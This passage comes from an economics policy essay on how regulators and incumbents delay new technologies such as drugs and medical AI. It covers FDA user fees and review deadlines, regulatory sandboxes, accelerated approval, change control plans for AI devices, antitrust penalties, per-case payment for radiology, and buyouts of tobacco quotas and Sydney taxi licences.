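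One of Ferguson's examples shows the risk to safety. A proposed rule would have required table saws to detect a finger and stop the blade. The company that held the patents on this technology had asked for the rule and stood to profit from it. Regulators withdrew the rule in August 2025 with Ferguson's support. But table saws injure tens of thousands of Americans a year, and regulators had estimated in 2023 that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by more than $1 billion a year. They could have dealt with the monopoly by making the rule conditional on cheap licences for the patents.

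### Deadlines and funded reviewers

Even an impartial regulator may be slow because it has too few staff. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications and spend the money on more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines. Since 1997 it has aimed to approve or refuse 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others.

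*Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) found that the average drug approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Approval times were already falling before the law and would have reached 20.4 months on that trend, so the law accounts for 6.2 months of the 10-month drop, mostly from its first five years. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, puts the median approval time at 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones.

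Several of the same economists then compared the health benefits of faster approval with the harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The upper limit on harm is deliberately pessimistic because it attributes every later safety withdrawal to the law and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. But it leaves out drugs that stayed on sale and turned out to have serious side effects. The benefit was converted from a monetary value based on drug sales, rather than counted from patients who lived longer.

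The law introduced new staff and deadlines together, so these studies cannot separate their effects. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff. The amount of funding seemed to matter much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. If that estimate is right, hiring alone could have produced much of the improvement.

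Deadlines may also have made decisions worse. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received the FDA's strongest warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. The corrected percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few mistakes can change the result considerably.

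Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, covered a longer period and again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more problems afterwards. They suggested that officials rush the last stage of a review, when they settle the label warnings and plan how to manage the drug's risks. However, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reported that the link between deadlines and later problems was neither robust nor statistically significant once they corrected the data and allowed for other differences between drugs. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency was partly defending its own record, but the criticism is plausible. Drugs with worrying trial results take longer to review, so they would often be approved close to the deadline even if the deadline did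 no harm.

The evidence for extra reviewers is therefore stronger than the evidence for tighter deadlines. Carpenter also preferred hiring to deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA recently tried tighter deadlines, under a voucher scheme that promised some companies a decision in one to two months. Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's new-drugs office, called this almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", RAPS reports. The scheme also gave companies a new privilege to lobby for, because it favoured drugs that fitted national priorities. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported in November that the FDA had quietly shelved it. The health department maintains that the pilot is still running, but the agency has awarded no vouchers since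 its commissioner left in May, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. The 22 vouchers awarded by then are too few to reveal much about safety.

Congress will soon have to revisit the balance between FDA staffing and review speed. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* explains that the current user-fee law expires on 30 September 2027 and that the FDA must send Congress its proposals by 15 January. Under one proposal, FDA staff would discuss a company's factory with the company three to six months before it applies for approval. The Chamber writes that manufacturing problems are a leading cause of delay even when a drug's trial results are strong. These early discussions could therefore save time without weakening the review of those results.

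### Sandboxes

Utah's AI prescription programme uses a regulatory sandbox, an idea that began in finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first one in 2015, and more than 50 countries have since copied it. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, describe how the British scheme works:

1. *Application.* The company shows that its product is a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers. It also needs a test plan and a way to compensate customers if something goes wrong.
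2. *Selection.* The regulator picks about 25 companies every six months and assigns each one a case officer.
3. *Testing.* The company sells to a limited number of customers under a restricted licence and reports regularly to the regulator.
4. *Exit.* After six months the company submits a final report and can apply for a permanent licence.

Companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, or roughly $700,000, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%. Since the regulator picks promising companies, Cornelli and colleagues compared early entrants with companies that had also been accepted but started later. Comparing participants with similar companies that never took part gave almost the same result. The revised version of the paper, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), adds that companies in the sandbox were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.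 *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) also reports signs of benefits beyond the participating companies.

None of this shows that customers were safe or better off. Cornelli and colleagues say the scheme was too new for them to measure its effects on consumers or financial stability. Most of the increase in investment came in the first two quarters after a company entered the scheme, when its six-month test had barely finished, so investors seem to have treated selection itself as an endorsement. Patients could make the same mistake about an AI doctor admitted to a state programme.

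A medical sandbox also needs stricter conditions than a financial one, because a regulator can make a company refund a lost payment but cannot reverse a stroke. Doctors who do not compete with the company should be able to see individual cases and pause the trial. The state should publish the outcomes, including injuries and missed diagnoses, next to those of similar patients in ordinary care, so that people can tell whether the AI did better.

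The state should also decide in advance when it would stop the trial. Suppose it tests an AI prescriber on 5,000 patients and will tolerate one serious error per 1,000. A program that just meets this standard would make five serious errors on average. If the state stops the trial at the tenth error, it has about a 3% chance of stopping that program and about a 93% chance of stopping one that makes serious errors three times as often.

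The last condition is an end date, after which the company must get ordinary approval or withdraw. Without one, a company could use a temporary waiver to avoid safety review permanently. The waiver could also become a barrier to entry, since a company that has one can keep selling while its rivals cannot. To avoid that, the state should accept every company that meets the published conditions, or at least hold regular application rounds as Britain does.

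### Accelerated approval

Drug regulators can also approve a product before the evidence is complete. In 1992, after pressure from AIDS activists, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. The agency can approve a drug based on an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit.

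Accelerated approval brought HIV drugs to patients years sooner, and the leukaemia drug Gleevec, first approved this way in 2001, greatly improved survival. But when Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs after at least five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 cases. The FDA had given full approval in 29.

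Companies often finish these trials late. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that 104 of the 278 drug applications with accelerated approval still had incomplete trials, and 35 of these had passed their planned completion dates. Recruitment can be slow because few patients will risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. But a company also has a financial reason to delay. If a drug earns $300 million a year and has a 40% chance of failing its trial, finishing a year late is worth $120 million on average.

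Accelerated approval can turn an entrant into an incumbent that defends its product against withdrawal. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found in 2019 that it did not work, and the FDA proposed to withdraw it in 2020. The company contested the decision, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. In December 2022, Congress tightened the rules with a law that lets the FDA insist that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, requires progress reports every six months and simplifies withdrawal. Starting the trial first seems the most useful change, because the company can enrol many of the patients before the drug becomes easier to get outside the trial.

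### Change plans for AI devices

AI software needs a different kind of staged approval because its developer can keep improving it. If every update needed a new FDA application, patients might spend months with a version that the developer already knew how to improve. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* describes the FDA's solution, the predetermined change control plan, on which the agency issued final guidance in December 2024. In the original application, the developer lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

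The pancreatic cancer company, for example, might plan to retrain its software every year on new blood samples. It would release the new version only if that version found at least as many cancers as the old one, with no more false alarms, on samples never used for training. A change outside the plan, such as using the test for a different cancer, would still need a new review.

If the plan's test allows each update to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could all pass and still leave the software ten points less accurate. Comparing each version with the original as well would prevent this. Reusing the same test samples is also risky, because a developer that sees the results will gradually tune its software to those samples.

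Justin Leventhal, of the advocacy group American Consumer Institute, wants change plans to become standard practice, but concedes in RealClearHealth's *The War on Medical AI Is Raising Your Healthcare Bill* that they are not yet. There is little evidence so far on whether they bring patients better software or let more faults through.

A change plan works best if someone also monitors how the software performs in use. Software can become less accurate without any update, for instance because a hospital buys a new scanner. CPI, written by a health-care lawyer and an investment adviser, objects that continuous monitoring favours large companies. It cites estimates that a digital health start-up needs $75,000 to $250,000 for basic regulatory and security work, and more than $500,000 if its product needs FDA clearance. A cost of $500,000 is $50,000 per hospital for a company that serves ten hospitals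 and $500 per hospital for one that serves a thousand. Hospitals may also prefer a supplier that seems sure to stay on good terms with the regulator.

Small companies also take longer to notice when their software's performance declines, because they have less data. Suppose the share of breast cancers a program detects falls from 90% to 80%. Its maker would need about 70 confirmed cancers to have an 80% chance of noticing the decline, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At four cancers per 1,000 mammograms, that means about 17,500 mammograms. A company whose software reads 100,000 a month would reach that number in about five days, while one whose software reads 2,000 a month would need almost nine months.

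Exempting small companies from monitoring would leave their patients less protected. Large companies' devices can also be unsafe. CPI cites a study in which publicly traded companies sold just over half of AI medical devices but accounted for more than 90% of recall events, though their devices may also have been in wider use. It would be better for hospitals to send results to a shared, independent monitoring service, which could check every company's software by the same method. If companies paid for the service in proportion to their sales, the cost would no longer fall hardest on the smallest. Pooling would help less with the statistical handicap, because the service would still need enough cases for each program.

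### Which errors each policy affects

The table below compares these policies by the approval error that each is meant to reduce and the one it may make more common.

| Policy | Error it reduces | Error it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| State supervision of professional boards | Blocking a good service that competes with board members | Allowing a harmful service because the supervisor lacks expertise |
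| Repeal of anticompetitive rules | Keeping out good products through needless requirements | Allowing injuries that a repealed rule would have prevented |
| More FDA reviewers | Delaying a good drug | No clear increase in either error |
| Review deadlines | Delaying a good drug | Approving a drug before settling its risks, though the evidence is disputed |
| Sandboxes | Delaying a good product for lack of evidence or funding | Exposing customers or patients to a harmful product during the test |
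| Accelerated approval | Delaying a good drug for a serious disease | Approving a drug that does not work and leaving it on sale |
| Change plans for AI devices | Delaying a better version of approved software | Releasing a worse version without a new review |
| Continuous monitoring | Leaving harmful software in use | Keeping out good software from small companies |

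## Policies that change what incumbents gain by blocking

The drug company in the earlier example earns $800 million from a year without copies, and hiring more FDA reviewers does not reduce that amount. While delay is worth that much, the company has a strong reason to look for new ways to cause it. A government can make obstruction less profitable by punishing it, changing how it pays incumbents, or compensating them for the income they will lose. These policies do not change safety review, though changing doctors' pay can affect how carefully anyone checks an AI's work.

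### How large a penalty has to be

If blocking a rival earns a company G, and there is a probability p that it will later have to pay a penalty F, blocking is profitable on average whenever G is greater than pF. The penalty therefore deters only if

F ≥ G / p.

If a company gains $1 billion from a delay and has a 25% chance of losing in court, the penalty must be at least $4 billion to cancel the expected gain. If the court only takes back the $1 billion, the company still has an expected profit of $750 million. The 25% must also account for schemes that nobody challenges. If half of all schemes are challenged in court and half of those suits succeed, the overall chance of losing is 25%.

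Actual penalties have been much smaller. Cephalon paid generic drug makers over $300 million to keep their versions of its drug Provigil off the market for six years, until April 2012. Its chief executive, Frank Baldino, said in 2006 that the deals had brought $4 billion in sales that no one expected. In 2011 a court ruled that Cephalon had obtained its patent by fraud, according to JD Supra, and in 2015 the company settled with the FTC for $1.2 billion. If making and selling the pills cost a quarter of the $4 billion, Cephalon gained $2.7 billion after paying the generic makers. Subtracting the settlement leaves $1.5 billion, so the deals would have been profitable even if Cephalon had known from the start that it would have to pay it.

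The $1.2 billion also included money that Cephalon owed anyway. Foley & Lardner's *FTC’s $1.2 Billion Disgorgement Settlement With Cephalon* explains that some of Cephalon's payments in separate settlements with buyers counted towards the total. If Cephalon had a 25% chance of losing, it would have taken $10.8 billion to deter the company. Teva had bought Cephalon for $6.8 billion in 2011, so no court could have collected that much from Cephalon alone.

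In 2018 the FTC won a federal court order requiring AbbVie and a partner to give up $448 million for using sham patent suits to delay generic versions of AndroGel. An appeals court agreed in 2020 that one of the suits was a sham but threw out the award. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a payday lender, that the law the FTC had relied on did not authorise awards of this kind, so the FTC would find it harder to win such a sum today.

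Buyers can still sue under antitrust law for three times what they overpaid. In the earlier example they overpay by $700 million, so they could claim $2.1 billion. That deters a company that stands to gain $800 million only if the buyers' chance of winning is above 38%. Under the CREATES Act, a brand company that refuses to sell samples can lose all its revenue from the drug during the delay. If that revenue is $1.2 billion, the Act deters the company only if its chance of losing in court is above two thirds. That seems achievable, because the generic maker mainly has to show that it could not buy samples on reasonable terms.

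Making cases easier to win is often better than increasing the penalty. If the chance of losing rose from 25% to 80%, a penalty of $1.25 billion would be enough to deter the $1 billion delay. A law presuming that reverse payments are illegal, a step the Supreme Court declined to take in *Actavis*, would make cases easier to win. Smaller penalties also do less damage when courts make mistakes. A company with an honest reason for its settlement might face a 5% chance of wrongly losing, which would cost it $200 million on average with a $4 billion penalty and about $63 million with the smaller one. But a presumption might make wrong verdicts more common.

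Governments cannot penalize most of what professions do to block new technology. The optometrists who lobbied South Carolina's legislature broke no law, and fining them for lobbying would violate their right to petition the government. Changing how professionals earn income avoids that problem.

### Paying per case instead of per review

In the earlier example, a radiology practice that earned $40 for each chest X-ray report ended up $10 worse off once AI took over the report. If the insurer instead paid $40 for the whole case, whether a radiologist or AI read the X-ray, the practice would keep the fee. It would also save $20 of a radiologist's time and still earn $10 from running the AI service, leaving it $30 better off. A salaried radiologist would neither gain nor lose directly, but might still fear losing the job.

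Payment per case creates the opposite danger, because every check by a radiologist costs the practice $20 and earns it nothing. Fooken and colleagues show that doctors' influence would then push the amount of required review below what is best for patients. In their example, at an AI capability of 2, AI can do 84% of reports alone, and patients would want a radiologist to check the other 16%. An insurer under doctors' influence would require checks in about 33% of cases if it paid for each check, but in none if it paid per case.

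An independent body should therefore set the minimum amount of human review before an insurer changes the payment. The insurer could also send a random sample of the AI's reports to outside radiologists and pay them separately. The practice would then have no financial reason to want more or fewer of these checks, and the results would show how many errors the AI makes.

Medicare tried a partial version of this reform in October 1983, when it stopped reimbursing hospitals for most of their costs and began paying a fixed amount for each patient admitted. It still reimbursed spending on buildings and equipment, so labour became more expensive relative to machines. Acemoglu and Finkelstein (2008), in *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries*, compared hospitals that had many Medicare patients with hospitals that had few. The ratio of capital to labour rose by about 4% a year over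 the first three years, mainly because hospitals cut labour. The average hospital also added about one facility, such as a CT scanner, to the roughly 25 it already had. This surprised people who had expected fixed payments to slow the spread of expensive technology.

The increase was clearest for CT scanners, open-heart surgery and neonatal intensive care. The increase in neonatal intensive care is odd, since Medicare covers hardly any newborns. Acemoglu and Finkelstein attribute it to spillovers from one part of a hospital to another, but the hospitals could also have differed in some way the study did not account for.

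Baker (2000), in *Managed Care and Technology Adoption in Health Care*, found the opposite relationship. Health maintenance organisations are insurers that provide care for a fixed premium and limit which services their members use. Where they had a larger market share, hospitals adopted MRI scanners more slowly between 1983 and 1993, and patients had markedly fewer scans. These insurers also bargained hard over prices, so how they paid is only one possible reason.

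The two findings are compatible because a fixed payment encourages a hospital to buy technology that lowers its costs and discourages it from buying technology that only adds to them. It therefore encourages hospitals to buy AI that replaces a radiologist's time, especially if the insurer reimburses the software separately, as Medicare did with equipment. It probably discourages them from buying the blood test for pancreatic cancer, which costs money now and prevents harm later, when another insurer may be covering the patient. A sensible policy would be to pay a fixed amount for reading X-rays but a separate fee for a new test of proven value.

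Neither study looked at AI or at doctors' political behaviour. A practice might also doubt that the new payment would last. If the insurer cut the $40 payment to $25, the practice and the insurer would each be $15 better off per case than before AI. If the insurer later cut it to $5, the practice would be $5 worse off per case than before AI, and by then it might be too late to object.

### Two buyouts

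A buyout deals with that fear by paying incumbents to give up a privilege altogether. One of the largest in the United States involved tobacco. From the 1930s, farmers could generally sell the main types only if they owned or rented a quota, which limited supply and kept the price up. Many owners had stopped farming and rented out their quotas. By the early 2000s, growers were losing customers to cheaper foreign leaf, and many were tired of paying rent, so they supported ending the system.

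Congress abolished tobacco quotas in 2004. Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra (2009), in *The Post-Buyout Experience*, put the payments to quota owners and growers at $9.6 billion over ten years. The government raised the money from tobacco manufacturers and importers. Owners received $7 per pound and active growers $3, so a grower who also owned the quota could get $10. About 358,000 of those eligible were owners who did not farm tobacco, and almost 57,000 were owners who did.

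The reform changed the industry quickly. Prices fell by more than 20%, and over half of tobacco farms stopped growing the crop within a year. Those that remained were much larger. Production fell to its lowest level in decades in 2005 and then partly recovered. In Kentucky, the number of tobacco farms dropped from just over 40,000 to about 8,500 over the ten years of a University of Illinois study, while productivity rose 44%, according to *Kentucky tobacco farmers provide model for deregulation, increased production and profit* (2012).

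The payments were generous. Dohlman and colleagues calculate that $7 per pound equalled 16 to 21 years of rent, depending on the type of tobacco. Because the money came in instalments, it was worth roughly 12 to 16 years of rent at a 5% discount rate. At that rate, a constant rent that lasted forever would be worth 20 years of rent, but demand was falling and the government had been cutting quotas. If owners expected the rent to shrink by 5% a year, their future rent was worth only about ten years of rent at its current level.

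New South Wales, the Australian state that includes Sydney, bought out its taxi licences less smoothly. A licence was worth A$367,000 in 2014, according to Startup Daily. The state legalised ride-hailing services such as Uber in late 2015 and offered owners A$20,000 per licence. In 2018, it introduced a levy of A$1 per taxi or ride-hailing trip, for at most five years, to fund the payments.

In September 2022 the state offered another A$100,000 for each Sydney licence. The taxi industry rejected this, and about two months later the state raised its offer to A$150,000, according to Fordham's *Passenger levy raised to fund taxi plate compensation*. Sydney licences were then selling for about A$30,000, The New Daily (2022) reported. The increase raised the cost of the package from A$645 million to A$905 million. Passengers now pay a levy of A$1.20 a trip, which will last until 2030.

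In return, the state removed the limit on taxi numbers, and anyone who qualifies can get a licence for A$200 a year, according to the NSW Government. The number of licensed taxis grew by about 5% after August 2023, according to the NSW Point to Point Transport Commissioner's *Annual Review 2023 2024*. The state's 2025 passenger survey, reported by the Narrandera Argus, found that taxi fares had fallen by 4% to 6% since 2024 but that fewer people were using taxis. Ride-hailing fares fell by as much, so cheap taxi licences may not have caused the drop. The buyout came seven years after ride-hailing became legal, so it did not help Uber enter the market.

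### Is it right to pay them?

Compensation often goes to people who did little to earn it, such as the tobacco quota owners who had left farming. In Sydney, the state's final offer was about five times the market price of a taxi licence at the time. Workers who lose their jobs to a new machine rarely get comparable compensation.

The best argument for compensating today's incumbents is that they may never have collected the rent. A driver who bought a Sydney licence for A$367,000 paid the previous owner in advance for years of protected income, and earned only an ordinary living afterwards. The economist Gordon Tullock called this the transitional gains trap in 1975. Abolishing the privilege without compensation would ruin the driver and leave the profit with the seller. Even an owner who received both payments got A$170,000, less than half of what that driver paid.

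The money also has to come from somebody. The tobacco levy fell on companies that would benefit from cheaper leaf, though smokers probably paid part of it. In Sydney, the levy was paid by passengers, who were supposed to gain from competition. Uber complained to the news agency AAP that it was a tax on consumers (reported in the Newcastle Herald).

Compensation may also encourage resistance elsewhere. A profession that watched Sydney's taxi owners turn down A$100,000 and get A$150,000 two months later could reasonably decide to refuse the first offer. A government can reduce this risk by announcing a single formula, such as five years of average past income, and lowering the payment for each year the group delays. It should pay only people who held a licence before the announcement, so that nobody buys one just to collect. But a group strong enough to block the reform can also demand a better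 formula, which is roughly what happened in New South Wales.

### Promises nobody can enforce

Compensation works only if incumbents trust that it will be paid. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce the result will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the legal rights. In politics, that would mean the winners from a new technology pay the losers to accept it. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2003) argues that such deals fail because no outside court can hold the people who control the government to their promises. The winners can stop paying once the losers give up their power, and losers who keep their power can take the money and block the technology anyway.

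Suppose a profession expects AI to cost its members $100 million a year for ten years, and the government offers them $120 million a year over the same period. If the members think there is a 20% chance each year that a new government will permanently end the payments, the offer is worth only about $430 million to them, against a loss of $1 billion. They will resist, even though the full ten years of payments would more than cover their losses.

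In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the idea in a laboratory experiment. They found that groups reached better outcomes when their members had more ways to commit themselves, even when players had to hand over some power to benefit. However, laboratory subjects play for small sums and do not face elections.

The tobacco buyout reduced the problem by letting recipients exchange their ten annual payments for an immediate lump sum from a bank. If Congress had later stopped the payments, it would have faced opposition from the banks as well as the farmers. Paying the whole sum on the day the privilege ends would be simpler still, but the incumbents could then return with new demands. Business Sydney describes letters in which the taxi trade in New South Wales is already lobbying again, this time for the same insurance category as ride-hailing drivers. That request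 may be fair, but it shows that a buyout leaves the lobby in place when most of its members stay in business. After the tobacco buyout, many growers left farming, so fewer people had a reason to ask for the quotas back.

### Compensation that looks like work

Doctors who distrust a promised payment may prefer a rule that requires them to check every AI report, since they would earn the money as they worked and a safety rule is hard to repeal. Politicians may prefer it too. Coate and Morris (1995), in *On The Form Of Transfers To Special Interests*, showed that politicians competing for votes may pay favoured groups in a wasteful, disguised way instead of the cheapest way when voters are unsure both what a policy does and whose side the politicians are on.

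Disguising a favour helps a minister only if voters are unsure about both the policy's effects and the minister's loyalties. If a health minister gives radiologists $50 million in cash, everyone can see the favour. If the minister instead orders a radiologist to sign every AI report, voters can't tell whether the rule protects patients or radiologists' income, and an honest minister might have issued the same order. The minister couldn't hide the favour this way if voters knew that the signatures prevented no errors, and would gain nothing by hiding it if everyone already knew the minister's loyalties.

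Disguised payment is not always wasteful. In the example of Fooken and colleagues, excess reviews cost patients only 67 cents for each dollar doctors gain. The insurer in that example would give up $1 of patient value for a 75-cent gain to doctors. If doctors had enough influence to lower that to 25 cents, the insurer would require far more reviews, including many of little use, and each dollar for doctors would cost patients $2. A cash payment would then be the cheaper way to support doctors' income.

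Everyone who pays premiums or health taxes funds an unneeded review, patients wait for a signature, and the requirement can continue indefinitely. At a 3% discount rate, a review that costs $50 million a year forever has a present value of about $1.7 billion, compared with about $850 million for paying doctors $100 million a year for ten years. The review work also keeps new doctors entering the specialty, so the group that wants the rule stays large. Cash payments would let some of those doctors retire or retrain.

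A legislature could limit this by giving each review requirement an expiry date and publishing how often reviewers catch a mistake. If each review cost $40 and radiologists corrected one AI report in 2,000, each correction would cost $80,000. Voters could then decide whether the corrections were worth the money, and a minister would find it harder to present a subsidy as a safety rule.

### Drug firms, professions and banks

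Penalties are the most suitable policy for drug companies. A company that pays a rival to stay out of the market has made an identifiable decision, its sales records show roughly what it gained, and it usually has enough money to pay. Compensating the company for the arrival of a generic makes little sense, because its patent has already rewarded it and, in the earlier example, full compensation would use up everything the generic's maker and the buyers gained.

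Professions need a different approach, because lobbying is legal and most members have done nothing a court could punish. AI can also save enough work to make compensating them affordable. If an AI reading costs $5 instead of the radiologist's $40, an insurer could pay the practice $20 for its lost margin and still save $15. Paying per case would usually be better where insurers or hospitals control doctors' pay, provided someone independent sets the minimum amount of review. A lump-sum buyout for existing licence holders only makes more sense where a specialty will lose most of its work and its members have little chance to retrain.

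A bank that blocks an app's access to customer accounts makes that decision itself, and its computers record it. A regulator that can inspect those records should have a high chance of proving the case, so the penalty need not be much larger than the bank's gain from blocking. If blocked access kept 10 million purchases of $50 on debit cards, the bank would earn about $2.35 million in card fees. If the bank had a 90% chance of losing the case, a penalty of about $2.6 million would remove the incentive. Data-access fees can cover the bank's connection costs, but if they also made up for lost card fees, customers would keep paying the charge that the app was meant to help them avoid.
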